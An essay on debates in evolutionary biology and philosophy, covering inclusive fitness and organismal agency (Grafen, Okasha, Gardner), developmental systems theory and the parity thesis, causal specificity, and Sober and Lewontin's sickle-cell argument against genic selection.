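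Grafen compared this with a model of an agent that has a range of possible behaviours and a quantity to maximize, and proved links between the two. If every bird in the same circumstances already does as well as it can, no allele is associated with greater success, so none becomes more common. If the birds all do equally badly, nothing changes for the moment, but a new allele that caused better behaviour would spread. If no existing allele is becoming more common and no possible new one could, every bird must be behaving as a maximizer would.

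For social behaviour, the quantity to maximize is inclusive fitness. Ågren explains that it suits this role better than a count of offspring because it excludes offspring due to the behaviour of an organism's neighbours and so depends on what the organism itself does. Only a quantity that depends on the organism's own behaviour could sensibly be its goal.

The proofs assume that each allele has a fair chance of reaching the offspring and that mutation does not itself change allele frequencies. For social behaviour, they also assume that costs and benefits add up, so that a second helper at a nest contributes as much as the first. A bird's "options" include only behaviours that the model allows genes to produce, so the bird can count as maximizing its fitness even if a behaviour outside that set would increase it further.

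Even when these assumptions hold, selection may not produce maximizers. Suppose that birds with one copy each of two alleles raise ten young, while birds with two copies of either raise eight. If the birds mate at random, each allele settles at a frequency of one half. Selection then stops changing the frequencies because the two alleles do equally well on average, yet half of the birds raise only eight young. Even if two of the more successful birds mate with each other, half of their young will have two copies of the same allele. Something similar happens in human populations exposed to malaria, where one copy of the sickle-cell allele protects against malaria and two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia.

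Grafen's links hold in this example, because a new allele that gave the advantage to every carrier would spread. But they do not imply that such a mutation will ever occur. The philosopher Samir Okasha describes other awkward cases in *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, an episode of the podcast Big Biology. In some models, gene frequencies cycle forever, even though selection is the only force acting on them. This can happen when three types of animal beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors, so that each does well until the type that beats it becomes common. Okasha thinks it was useful to ask when selection leads to adaptation, but he doesn't accept every step of Grafen's argument.

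Dawkins had a different complaint about inclusive fitness, which he defined as the property of an organism that "will appear to be maximized when what is really being maximized is gene survival". Hamilton approved of the definition. Ågren reports that Dawkins also called the concept a brilliant "last-ditch rescue attempt" to save the organism as the level at which biologists think about selection. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, who preferred Hamilton's calculations with genes, called inclusive fitness an "absolute swine to calculate".

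The word "really" in this definition seems too strong. In a population that cycles forever, selection doesn't maximize the survival of any allele either, so such cases are a problem for Dawkins as well as Grafen. The gene's version also uses metaphor. In one paper, Hamilton made his argument vivid by asking readers to imagine for a while that genes had intelligence and some freedom of choice. Dawkins has a stronger case when he says, as he already did in 1981, that the gene's version is simpler. In his 2024 book, he allows readers to treat either the organism or the gene as the maximizing agent.

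### Okasha's two kinds of agent-talk

Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) distinguishes two things that biologists describe as agents. In his "type 1" thinking, the agent is something that evolved, usually an organism. A biologist might say that a cactus has the goal of survival and that its spines are a strategy against animals that would eat it. In type 2 thinking, the agent is natural selection itself, as when Darwin described it as "daily and hourly scrutinizing" living things for any advantage. Okasha defends type 1 thinking in suitable cases and thinks type 2 usually misleads.

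Type 2 thinking misleads because it makes every case of selection look like the simplest one, in which the best variant takes over in a constant environment and average fitness climbs to a peak. In the population with alleles A and a, an agent choosing the best birds would be unlikely to have stopped with half of them at a disadvantage. One kind of talk can therefore be justified where the other isn't, and a biologist can't show that an organism is well adapted merely by showing that selection has acted on its ancestors.

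In a review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Robert Wilson writes that Okasha concludes the search for adaptations "must ultimately be justified on empirical rather than theoretical grounds". Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, replied that this misses how biologists use the idea. They usually want to explain why a trait varies between individuals or species, rather than ask whether it is perfect, and an agent with a goal helps them make testable predictions. All models contain fictions. Biologists who study rabbit populations, for example, use fractions of a rabbit, and this is not considered a mistake.

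To predict the best version of a trait, a biologist still has to decide what it is best for. Gardner thinks R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection provides the answer. The theorem relates the increase in fitness that selection causes to heritable differences in fitness, and Gardner reads it as identifying the organism as the agent and its own fitness as the goal. When relatives affect one another, the goal in a modified version of the theorem is inclusive fitness. Neither version predicts that organisms will reach the goal, so Gardner can accept Okasha's awkward cases and still treat organisms as agents.

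Gardner also treats individual genes as agents, but he defines a gene as a single physical copy of a piece of DNA, whereas Dawkins's selfish gene was all the copies together. Gardner's gene may gain by helping copies of itself elsewhere, so it can be altruistic. He points out that biologists often contrast the interests of the genes an animal got from its mother with those of the genes it got from its father. An allele as a whole has no single parent of origin, because its copies came from the mother in some animals and from the father in others.

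Gardner's reply is convincing as a defence of a research method. It gives biologists a reason to ask what a hare's body would look like if the hare were trying to maximize its inclusive fitness. But the method works just as well for the spines of a cactus, so we cannot infer from its success whether the hare is trying to do anything.

### Unity of purpose

Okasha argues that we can treat an organism as an agent only if it has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, the organism's fitness. He compares this to human psychology, where we would struggle to say what a person wanted if they had several personalities with incompatible beliefs and goals. A similar problem arises when a plant grows the organs for making pollen but its mitochondrial genes prevent it from making any. Its organs suggest that it is trying to reproduce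 through pollen, but its failure to make pollen suggests otherwise.

Wilson finds the condition hard to apply. If every trait has to serve the organism's fitness, few organisms will pass, because biologists find conflicts between genes nearly everywhere. If the condition tolerates some conflict, it no longer tells us when to stop treating the organism as the agent, since we could say that the plant puts up with its mitochondrial genes. Wilson also discusses red fire ants, in which workers that carry a particular allele of the gene Gp-9 kill certain queens that lack it. A biologist might say that the allele is eliminating its rival, but Wilson asks why the ants shouldn't be the agents here, since whole ants smell the queens and kill them.

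On Big Biology, Okasha says that unity is a matter of degree and that breaches of it are local. This seems the best answer to Wilson, but if it is right, "is this organism an agent?" may have no general answer, and biologists will have to ask it about particular traits. In a male-sterile plant, for example, genes may conflict sharply over making pollen but work together in growing towards light.

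### How a body becomes unified

Organisms usually have unity of purpose because of how they reproduce. When the two alleles at each place on an animal's chromosomes have an equal chance of entering an egg or sperm, an allele can gain only by increasing the number of young that the animal or its relatives raise. If an allele helps a hare raise 10 per cent more young, the alleles at thousands of other places on its chromosomes also reach 10 per cent more young on average. Selfish genetic elements such as the t haplotype are the exceptions.

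A hare's billions of cells cooperate largely because they all descend from one fertilised egg, not because of the lottery. Nearly all of them will die without contributing to another hare. But apart from new mutations they are genetically identical, so r in Hamilton's rule is 1 between them. Selection can therefore favour a skin cell that leaves no descendants of its own if it sufficiently increases the number of eggs or sperm that do.

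Dawkins explained the importance of this single-cell stage, or bottleneck, with two imaginary seaweeds. One reproduces when chunks break off and grow into new plants, and the other releases single cells. If a mutation makes a cell divide faster but harms the rest of the plant, the mutant cells in the first seaweed can pass into a new plant together with normal cells and go on exploiting them. In the second, each new plant grows from either a mutant cell or a normal one. A plant made entirely of mutant cells has no normal cells to exploit, so the mutant cells themselves suffer all the harm from the mutation.

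The bottleneck also lets selection redesign complex organs. A plant that only grows and breaks apart can alter its existing tissues, but one that begins again from a single cell can develop differently from the start. In a passage reproduced in *selfish gene summary* (2018), Dawkins says that vehicles with a bottlenecked life cycle prospered and "became more discrete and vehicle-like". He thought this success explains why biologists noticed organisms first and regarded genes as part of the organisms' machinery.

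A bottleneck doesn't always fully align the interests of an organism's genes, as the conflict over pollen between mitochondria and the cell nucleus shows. The genes must also leave the body by the same route. Dawkins includes this condition in *This Is My Vision Of "Life"*, where he defines an organism as the set of phenotypic effects with "a single route of exit of the genes into the future". By this definition, a reed warbler and the young cuckoo it feeds aren't one organism, because the cuckoo's genes influence the warbler's behaviour but leave through the cuckoo's own eggs or sperm.

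The gene's-eye view therefore explains much of why organisms are unified. Ågren counts this as one of its strengths, and prefers to describe an organism as an "adaptive compromise" between genes whose interests mostly agree. Dawkins made the related point that the more outlaw genes a vehicle contains, the less it deserves the name. But explaining how genes came to form a unified body doesn't show that the body isn't unified. The explanation gives the reason to treat a hare differently from a herd of deer, whose members can each leave descendants at the others' expense.

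### Acting as if, and wanting

In *The Genetic Book of the Dead*, Dawkins writes that the whole organism really is an agent that strives towards goals. It has the limbs, the sense organs and the brain that makes decisions. It tries one route after another to find food until its appetite is satisfied, and it startles and runs from predators. He calls the organism the unit of action and the gene the unit that survives. He does not regard this as a retreat from the gene's-eye view, and complains that people mistake the organism's agency for a weakness in that view. Still, his position goes further than the "approximation" of 1976, and its tone is very different from that of his 1994 remark about burying the vehicle.

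He names survival and reproduction as the organism's usual goals, and for social insects he includes the welfare of sisters and other relatives. His description of behaviour supports a narrower claim, that the hungry animal aims at food. It tries one route after another until it has eaten, then stops searching, whether or not the meal will ever help it breed. To show that it also aims at reproduction, we would need to find that it changes course when eating would not help it breed.

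Okasha is stricter about which organisms can literally want things. He distinguishes several senses of "agent". In the weakest sense, an agent is anything that acts. A rat is an agent in this sense when it presses a lever, but not when an experimenter pushes its paw onto the lever. In the most demanding sense, an agent deliberates and represents its goal in its mind. He thinks biologists borrow the language of wanting from this last sense and mostly use it as a metaphor. It is literally true of people and possibly of some other animals, but he doesn't believe it literally describes an earthworm. He treats the case of bees, which can solve surprisingly difficult puzzles, as a question for experiments.

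One of his examples shows how easily the metaphor misleads. Biologists may say that a female rat kills her injured young because she knows they won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them. Saving resources may be why selection favoured the behaviour, but the rat herself may be responding to a smell, or to a pup that doesn't move properly, with no view about resources. The mathematics of maximization is the same whether she is weighing resources or responding to a cue, because it applies to any mechanism that produces the same behaviour in the conditions the model covers.

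Therefore, an organism that acts as if it were maximizing its inclusive fitness may want to do so, but the behavior alone never shows that it does. Describing organisms this way also gives them surprisingly few interests of their own. Hamilton designed inclusive fitness so that an organism's success would track that of its alleles, and an organism that maximized it perfectly would do just what best spread those alleles. A hare's hunger is a better candidate for an interest of the hare's own. Selection favored hunger because hungry ancestors left more young, but eating grass satisfies it whether or not the hare reproduces.

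## Developmental systems theory and the case against privileging genes

Dawkins and his critics disagree about whether a hare's long legs benefit the hare or its alleles, but most of them agree that evolution works on traits inherited through genes. Developmental systems theory rejects this starting point. Besides genes, a young hare receives an egg cell full of working machinery, a womb, milk, gut bacteria and a field to live in, and it could not become an adult without them. The theory's proponents see no good reason to call the DNA the hare's inheritance and everything else its surroundings.

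The psychologist Susan Oyama set out the main argument in *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985). In the 1990s the philosopher Paul Griffiths and the psychologist Russell Gray turned it into an account of evolution. They opposed the idea that DNA contains a program for building an organism, which Dawkins had expressed in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he described downy willow seeds falling outside. Most of each seed is cellulose fluff, but he thought only the DNA mattered, and said it was raining programs: "It couldn't be any plainer if it were raining floppy disks."

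### A life cycle built in stages

*Developmental Systems Theory*, an overview of the field, calls it a truism that genes and environment interact to produce every trait. The theory makes the more ambitious claim that the organism and its surroundings construct each stage of the life cycle from what the previous stage left behind, without a program that lays out the cycle in advance.

The psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb's experiments on mallards, for example, showed that a preference that looks genetically fixed can depend partly on sounds that the embryos themselves make. A newly hatched duckling that has never heard an adult duck will normally approach a loudspeaker playing a mallard mother's call rather than one playing a chicken's. Ducklings start calling inside the egg a few days before they hatch. When Gottlieb silenced some embryos and kept them where they could not hear others, they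 no longer reliably chose the mallard call after hatching.

A defender of genetic programs could answer that genes also help build the duckling's voice, so the program includes the sound. Oyama replies that the "program" is then the whole sequence of events, including the sound and the hearing of it, and is no longer something in the DNA.

Griffiths and Gray called everything that contributes to an organism's life cycle the developmental system. For a songbird, it includes genes, the structure of the egg cell, gut microbes, the nest, the warmth of a brooding parent, the food the parents bring, the songs the chick hears and the habitat it grows up in. Together, these resources produce a life cycle that recurs in each generation. In *Developmental Systems Theory as a Process Theory*, Griffiths and Stotz stress that the basic unit is this life cycle, a process, rather than the collection of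 resources.

According to developmental systems theory, natural selection acts on differences between life cycles. If some hares had gut bacteria that let them digest a tough winter plant, and mothers passed the bacteria to their young, their life cycle could spread through the population without any change in the hares' own alleles, so someone who counted only those alleles would miss it.

### The parity thesis

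The theory's most disputed claim is the parity thesis, which holds that no principled difference in causal role sets genes apart from all other causes of development. People often confuse this with the much weaker claim that genes can't build anything by themselves. Dawkins accepted the weaker claim, since he compared genes to a recipe for a cake, and a recipe is useless without a kitchen.

The parity thesis challenges anyone who privileges genes to state the role that makes genes special, such as being copied, carrying information or accounting for differences between individuals. According to the thesis, once someone states that role precisely, either some other causes of development also fill it or genes do not fill it.

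The thesis allows that genes may matter more than anything else for a particular trait, and that DNA and a nest are chemically different. To refute it, a critic has to find a role that only genes fill and that matters for explaining development or evolution. Being made of DNA is unique to genes, but it doesn't explain development or evolution on its own.

### What else passes between generations

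Copying seems a promising reason to privilege genes. In a 1978 review of *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Patrick Bateson joked that if a bird is a gene's way of making another gene, we could equally call it a nest's way of making another nest. Since birds and nests need each other, it seems arbitrary to start with the genes.

Dawkins replied in *The Extended Phenotype* that a nest, like an organism, does not pass on changes in its own structure. If a bird uses a pine needle where its species usually uses grass, that will not cause its young to build nests with pine needles. This is a good answer to the joke, but it also provides a test that some other resources pass.

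Common toadflax normally has lopsided flowers like a snapdragon's. In the 1740s Linnaeus described a form whose flowers are symmetrical all the way round. Pilar Cubas, Coral Vincent and Enrico Coen reported in 1999 that the difference comes from methylation, the attachment of small chemical tags to DNA. In the symmetrical plants, heavy methylation switches off a gene called *Lcyc*. They can pass this state on through their seeds, although some lose the tags as they grow and produce more normal flowers. Geneticists often call such variants epialleles and treat them much like ordinary alleles. This extends the gene's-eye view only modestly, but it requires accepting that two plants can differ heritably without a relevant difference in DNA sequence.

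A pea aphid inherits *Buchnera* bacteria from its mother before it is born. The bacteria live inside the aphid's cells and supply several amino acids that it needs but can't get enough of from plant sap. If an experimenter kills the bacteria with antibiotics, the aphid grows poorly and leaves few or no offspring. *Buchnera* is one of the clearest examples of inheritance outside an animal's own chromosomes, but it is weaker evidence for parity than it first appears, because the bacteria have genes too. Dawkins could describe the partnership as two sets of replicators that reach the next generation by the same route.

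Learned song is harder to describe in this way. A young male zebra finch copies the song of an older male, and if he grows up without hearing one, he sings abnormally. In 2009 Olga Fehér and her colleagues used males raised this way as tutors for young birds, which then tutored others. The pupils copied their tutors' odd songs with small changes, and within three or four generations the songs were close to those of wild finches. A change in song can therefore pass from bird to bird without any change in DNA, unlike a change in a pine needle. But the copies changed in a consistent direction, presumably because the finches also inherit, by other routes, a tendency to learn some sounds more readily than others.

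These cases refute the claim that only DNA sequence passes heritable differences from parent to offspring, but they do not show that the other routes can build complex adaptations as DNA does.

### Extending the replicator

The philosopher Kim Sterelny, with Kelly Smith and Michael Dickison, proposed a compromise in 1996. They agreed with Oyama and Griffiths that genes have no unique role in development, but agreed with Dawkins that replicators are special, so they counted some non-genetic resources as replicators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on their account, one thing is a copy of another only if the process that produced it has the biological function of preserving what the original does, and the copy can itself be copied. Learned song, some symbionts (organisms that live in close association with another species) and burrows that successive generations of animals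 use can qualify as replicators.

Dawkins would treat the burrow as an effect of genes for burrowing. The encyclopedia suggests that biologists can redescribe any case of one kind as a case of the other, and that the two descriptions differ mainly in convenience. This may not hold when the burrow itself varies. If two families of animals with the same alleles live in burrows of different depths, and the young in the deeper burrow survive better, an explanation that mentions only genes for burrowing omits the reason they survive better.

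The compromise draws a principled line that includes genes and many other things but excludes gravity. A root needs gravity to grow downwards, but no process evolved to pass gravity from one plant to its seedlings. Griffiths and Gray wanted to include such persistent features of the world, because a lineage can change how it uses them. In red-eared slider turtles, for example, eggs that stay at about 26°C produce males and eggs at about 31°C produce females. The mother determines which temperatures her young experience by choosing where to lay, even though she doesn't copy the temperature of the ground.

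Sterelny, Smith and Dickison have the stronger argument about evolution. The mother's choice of nest site is what changes in the turtle lineage, and we can say so without counting warmth as part of what evolves. Griffiths and Gray's wider list is more useful for explaining how a turtle becomes male, because an experimenter studying that should vary temperature.

The history of biology also supports partly separating genes from other developmental resources. In the mid-twentieth century, evolutionary biologists largely left development out of their theory and still made advances that the encyclopedia calls "staggering". This worked because an animal's other resources are often much the same whichever allele it carries. The approach can fail where those resources differ and the difference is heritable, as with the burrows.

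### Do genes carry information?

Biologists often say that genes are special because they carry information. In the simplest sense, one thing carries information about another if knowing the first reduces our uncertainty about the second. Genes do this, but so does the temperature of a turtle's nest, from which we can predict the sex of the hatchlings. We usually treat the genes as the message and the environment as a fixed channel that carries it. Griffiths and Gray pointed out that we could just as well hold the genes fixed and treat the environment as the message.

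In 2000 the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith defended a richer sense in which genes carry information. A computer program contains instructions because a programmer chose each line for what it does. He argued that natural selection has played a comparable part in the history of genes, since a sequence is there because of the effects that earlier copies had. Cold weather also affects embryos, but it doesn't occur because of those effects. This sense of information also allows for mistakes, because a mutated gene can fail to do what selection preserved it for.

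But selection has also shaped many other influences on development. A gull's eggs are warm because brooding helped earlier embryos survive, and a mammal's milk contains what it does because those contents benefited earlier young. By Maynard Smith's criterion, the warmth and the milk carry information too. He could reply that selection shaped brooding by sorting alleles, so the warmth gets its meaning from the gull's genes. This is plausible for brooding, but it would not work for a local dialect of birdsong, which can spread or disappear while the alleles stay the same.

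Critics of genetic programs accept a narrower kind of genetic information. Griffiths and the philosopher Karola Stotz call it "Crick information", after Francis Crick, who held that cells can use the order of letters in DNA or RNA to determine the order of amino acids in a protein, but cannot do the reverse. DNA does determine the order of amino acids, at least in part, but this doesn't show that it contains a program for growing a willow tree, as Dawkins claims in his passage about the seeds.

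### Dimmers, switches and bits

The philosophers Kenneth Waters and James Woodward offered a different reason to single out DNA, a property they called causal specificity. A cell needs many things to make a protein, but most of them only determine whether production goes ahead, whereas different changes to the DNA produce many different proteins.

Waters added that biologists usually look for causes that actually differ between the cases they are comparing. Two bacteria may contain different RNA even though both have the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. A difference in their DNA can explain this, but the shared enzyme can't. This is a serious challenge to parity because it accepts that every cause is necessary but gives a reason for treating some differently from others.

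Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned the idea into a quantity. They asked how much an experimenter would learn about an effect, E, by setting a cause, C, to a chosen value:

I(E; Ĉ) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits and eight have 3. The hat on C shows that the experimenter sets C rather than observing it. The difference between the two entropies is the mutual information between the intervention and the effect.

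In a simple example, one position in a stretch of DNA is equally likely to hold any of the four bases, and an enzyme always copies it correctly into RNA. Before the experimenter sets the base, the RNA letter could be any of four, so the uncertainty about it, H(E), is 2 bits. Afterwards there is no uncertainty, so the specificity of the DNA is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. An enzyme that is only on or off can have a specificity of at most 1 bit, however essential it is.

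The result depends heavily on how often each state occurs. If the enzyme works only half the time, the choice of base makes a difference only half the time, and the specificity of that one position falls to 1 bit, which is now also the enzyme's specificity. With ten independent positions instead of one, the DNA's specificity is 10 bits and the enzyme's is 1. If every DNA molecule under study is identical, the DNA's specificity is zero. Griffiths and colleagues therefore argue that specificity is not well defined until we give the probabilities of the cause's states.

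This matters because cells have other ways to vary their proteins. In animals and plants, a cell often splices the RNA copy of a gene, cutting out some segments and joining the rest. By keeping different segments, it can make several proteins from one gene. The fruit fly gene *DSCAM*, which makes a surface protein found mainly in nerve cells, is an extreme case. The cell keeps one of 12 versions of one segment, one of 48 of a second, one of 33 of a third and one of 2 of a fourth, which gives 12 × 48 × 33 × 2 = 38,016 possible proteins.

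The philosopher Marcel Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, goes through the figures that Griffiths and colleagues calculated for this gene and its relatives:

| Case | DNA | Splicing |
|---|---|---|
| *DSCAM* in the nerve cells of one fly's brain | 0 bits | 15.2 bits |
| Two related human genes, with 3 splice variants each | 1 bit | 1.6 bits |
| About 100 vertebrate genes for cell adhesion, with about 150 variants each | 6.6 bits | 7.2 bits |

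In all three cases, splicing is at least as specific as DNA. Weber points out that the calculations treat all the variants as equally common, which is unlikely. If a few variants were far more common than the rest, the figures for splicing could be much lower.

His main objection concerns which variation to count. He prefers to count the changes that biologically normal interventions could produce. Natural processes have a reasonable chance of causing such changes, and the rest of the organism can keep functioning normally after them, as with a mutation in a single DNA letter. He rejects counting everything physically possible because that would include far-fetched scenarios, such as the cell's whole system for translating RNA into protein changing after every step. He also rejects counting only the variation that exists in one population, because the answer would then depend too much on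 the population.

Weber argues that, by this standard, DNA has far more potential variation than splicing does. The splicing machinery recognises short signals in the RNA that mark where to cut. If it changed to recognise different signals, the same RNA would be very unlikely to contain a suitable set of them, and splicing would stop. The 38,016 variants are therefore close to the limit for that gene. But for a gene with 6,000 coding letters, there are 18,000 possible sequences that differ by one letter and about 160 million that differ by two. Many of these changes would leave the protein the same or harm the fly, but the range is still enormous.

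Weber's argument succeeds for comparisons across evolutionary time but is less convincing about development. Splicing explains why two nerve cells in the same fly have different surface proteins, and the mutations their DNA might have had are irrelevant to that difference. So the specificity of DNA supports the gene's-eye view of evolution better than it supports the idea of a genetic program for building a body.

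It is also unclear whether one number can capture what people mean by specificity. In *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, Pierrick Bourrat argues that the term covers at least two concepts and that existing measures mostly capture only one. The two differ in the genetic code, where DNA letters have fine-grained control over the protein but their relation to it is far from one-to-one. The letters specify amino acids in groups of three, and there are 64 possible groups but only 20 standard amino acids and a stop signal. If all 64 groups are equally likely, choosing among them takes 6 bits, but only about 4.2 of those bits affect the result.

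In practice, most biologists side with Waters and Woodward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Developmental Biology* reports that the vast majority of developmental biologists prefer genetic explanations, but adds that these explanations don't rule out other causes. Their preference may reflect how precisely they can alter a gene as much as any belief that genes control development.

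### Noble's challenge and the geneticists' replies

The physiologist Denis Noble has attacked gene-centred biology more broadly. In *How the Central Dogma and the Theory of Selfish Genes Misled Evolutionary and Medical Sciences*, Noble and Noble (2025) argue that organisms control their genes as much as genes control organisms. They note that DNA copied outside a living cell has about one error per 4,000 to 10,000 letters, while a cell's proofreading can reduce this to one in 10 billion. The accuracy that Dawkins required of a good replicator therefore depends on the cell as well as the DNA.

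This is correct and fits developmental systems theory well, but it doesn't follow that the cell passes on heritable differences in the way DNA does. When a mutation damages a gene for a proofreading enzyme, the cell's descendants copy their DNA less accurately, and they inherit that fault through the DNA.

Noble and Noble also accuse Dawkins of changing what he means by "gene". In a 2009 debate, the biologist Lynn Margulis challenged him with *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism covered in rows of tiny hairs. Earlier experiments had shown that if a row is reversed, the cell's descendants can inherit the reversed row for hundreds of generations with no change in their DNA. Dawkins said he would gladly accept this as an "honorary" gene. Noble and Noble argue that if anything inherited can become a gene, the theory is a tautology that no experiment could disprove.

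The charge is fair against the slogan that selection acts on genes, if "gene" can mean anything heritable. It is less damaging to Williams's definition, which requires selection to be several times stronger than the rate at which the inherited thing changes. Biologists can measure both. In thale cress, methylation at a single site changes spontaneously a few times in every 10,000 generations. This is tens of thousands of times faster than a DNA letter mutates, but slow enough that a site giving a 5 per cent advantage would meet the definition. A tag that usually disappears within two or three generations would not meet it unless its benefit were huge.

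The main disagreement is over how many inherited tags last long enough to matter for adaptation. Noble and Noble say there is overwhelming evidence that environmental effects reach eggs and sperm. The geneticists Deborah Charlesworth, Nicholas Barton and Brian Charlesworth had answered earlier, similar claims in *The sources of adaptive variation* (2017). They accepted that some epigenetic changes pass between generations but argued that most are too unstable to contribute much to adaptation, and that when biologists trace an adaptation to its source, they overwhelmingly find differences in DNA sequence. Mammals are an especially hard case for Noble because they erase most methylation twice, once in the early embryo and again in the cells that will become eggs or sperm.

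Studies of people are hard to interpret for another reason. Noble and Noble cite a 2025 study by Connie Mulligan and her colleagues, which found that methylation in Syrian families differed according to whether women had lived through violence while pregnant, with differences also appearing in their grandchildren. But when a woman is pregnant with a daughter, the cells that will become the daughter's eggs are already forming. The violence may have affected those cells directly, so a difference in the grandchildren doesn't show that the effect would reach a generation with no exposure.

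Noble and Noble's argument is weaker when they attribute the tendency of schizophrenia to run in families mainly to shared conditions. In 1966 the psychiatrist Leonard Heston followed 47 people who had been separated within days of birth from mothers with schizophrenia. Five developed the illness, compared with none of 50 similar people whose mothers did not have it. Conditions in the womb might explain some of this difference, but a shared home can't. Noble and Noble are more convincing when they say that the many genetic variants associated with common diseases usually have small effects and have led to few cures. This is disappointing for medicine, but it doesn't show which inherited differences natural selection has acted on.

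### Upbringing and what a bird prefers

Non-genetic inheritance can determine what an animal seeks even when it contributes little to the evolution of complex organs. Village indigobirds in Africa lay their eggs in the nests of red-billed firefinches, which raise the chicks. Young male indigobirds learn the firefinch's song, and females later prefer males that sing it.

Robert Payne and his colleagues had captive Bengalese finches, which indigobirds don't normally use as hosts, raise some indigobird chicks. The males learned the songs of Bengalese finches. The females preferred males that sang those songs, and chose the nests of Bengalese finches to lay their eggs in.

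A gene's-eye biologist can explain why indigobirds learn from whoever raises them. In the wild, this learning leads them to suitable mates and to hosts that can rear their young, so selection presumably favoured alleles that made it possible. But two sisters, one raised by firefinches and the other by Bengalese finches, could carry the same alleles and still look for different mates and nests. An ethologist would have to know which species raised each sister to predict which song will attract her.

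## Whether genic selection is a causal claim or bookkeeping

A biologist can accept that DNA has a special role in heredity and still deny that selection acts on genes. Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist at Harvard, took this position in 1977, writing that however much power Dawkins gave to genes, he could not give them "direct visibility to natural selection". A fox catches a slow hare regardless of which stretch of DNA made the hare slow.

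In 1980 the philosopher William Wimsatt made a related objection, that gene frequencies are a kind of bookkeeping. On this view, changes in allele frequencies record the results of selection as a shop's accounts record its sales. The accounts can be complete and accurate without explaining why anyone bought anything. Gould adopted the comparison, and it became the standard objection to genic selection, selection described as acting on single alleles, each with its own fitness.

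### Dawkins's replies

Dawkins answered Gould in 1981 that he could not imagine what it would mean for genes to be directly visible to selection. He wrote that genes of course have to work through bodies, which is why most of *The Selfish Gene* is about how bodies behave. In the hare example, a chain of causes runs from F, through the hare's legs, to more copies of F. Gould's objection concerns the middle of this chain and doesn't show that F isn't at the beginning.

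Dawkins returned to the bookkeeping charge in *The Genetic Book of the Dead*. In a passage that Znews published in Vietnamese, he objects that a bookkeeper merely records past transactions, and that an entry in the ledger doesn't cause the next one, whereas genes do affect what happens next. Altering the DNA in a fertilised egg can change the hare that grows from it, but altering last year's accounts would not change next year's sales. Publishers Weekly's 2024 review of the book quotes a more cautious version of the claim, that genes "cause (in a statistical sense) their own survival".

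The ledger in Wimsatt's comparison is the list of allele frequencies. Dawkins is right that genes are not ledgers, but that does not contradict the comparison. Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that a difference in DNA can make one hare faster than another, but they disagree about whether an allele's fitness, its average success in all the bodies that carry it, identifies something that selection acts on. The words "in a statistical sense" matter because an average can hide opposite effects.

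### The sickle-cell calculation

In *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection* (1982), the philosopher Elliott Sober and Richard Lewontin used a case of this kind to argue against genic selection. They were answering biologists who argued that, since we can describe all evolution by natural selection by giving each allele a fitness, it is simplest to suppose that all selection is for or against single alleles.

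Their example was a human gene for part of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The gene has a common allele, A, and a sickle-cell allele, S. One copy of S protects against malaria, but two copies cause anaemia. Suppose that where malaria is common, people with one copy of each allele (AS) have a fitness of 1, AA people have a fitness of 0.85, and SS people have a fitness of 0 because they all die before they can have children.

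To find the fitness of an allele, we average over the partners it may have. Let q be the frequency of S. If people mate at random, a copy of S has a chance q of sharing a body with another S and a chance 1 − q of sharing it with A. The same chances apply to a copy of A. Therefore:

fitness of S = (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0 = 1 − q

fitness of A = (1 − q) × 0.85 + q × 1 = 0.85 + 0.15q

| Frequency of S | Fitness of S | Fitness of A | Next generation |
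|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.85 | S becomes more common |
| 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.87 | no change |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | S becomes less common |

S looks like an excellent allele when it is rare, because it nearly always occurs beside A, but like a bad one when it is common and often occurs beside another S. This happens even though nothing about haemoglobin or malaria changes between the rows of the table.

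The middle row was Sober and Lewontin's strongest evidence. Of every 1,000 children born at this equilibrium, about 756 are AA, 227 are AS and 17 are SS. If we treat fitness as the chance of surviving to adulthood, about 113 of the AA children and all 17 of the SS children die young. Selection is killing about one child in eight, but the alleles have equal fitness and their frequencies stay the same, so someone who saw only the allele fitnesses would think selection had stopped.

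Allele fitnesses can also be the same in two populations that are about to evolve very differently. In a second population, the fitnesses might be 0.85 for AA, 0.99 for AS and 1 for SS. When S has a frequency of 0.01, the fitness of S is again 0.99 and that of A is 0.85. But in this population S will eventually replace A, whereas in the first it will stop spreading at a frequency of about 0.13. To predict this difference, we need the fitnesses of the genotypes, the pairs of alleles.

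Sober and Lewontin concluded that we can always calculate allele fitnesses from genotype fitnesses, but that the allele fitnesses are artifacts that don't correspond to causes. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Sober supported this conclusion by defending the general principle that a factor promotes an effect only if it makes the effect more likely in some circumstances and less likely in none. The sickle-cell allele S fails this test, since it protects a child who also has the normal allele A and kills a child who has another S.

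### The other allele as part of the environment

The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher replied in *The Return of the Gene* (1988) that an allele's partner is part of its environment. Biologists already accept that a trait can be good in one place and bad in another. Dark peppered moths are harder for birds to see on soot-blackened trees and easier on pale ones. If a county contains both sooty and clean woods, Sober's principle seems to imply that there is no selection for dark colouring there. It is more natural to say that selection favours dark moths in the sooty woods and pale moths in the clean ones.

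We can treat alleles in the same way. A copy of S has a fitness of 1 beside A and 0 beside another S, while a copy of A has a fitness of 0.85 beside another A and 1 beside S. As S becomes more common, these four fitnesses stay the same and only the frequency of each environment changes.

Sterelny and Kitcher concluded that biologists can often describe the same selection correctly in more than one way, and that no fact settles which description picks out the real target. Philosophers call this position pluralism. Pluralists can defend the gene's-eye view against the charge that it gets the causes wrong, but they can't claim that selection is really for genes and only appears to be for organisms.

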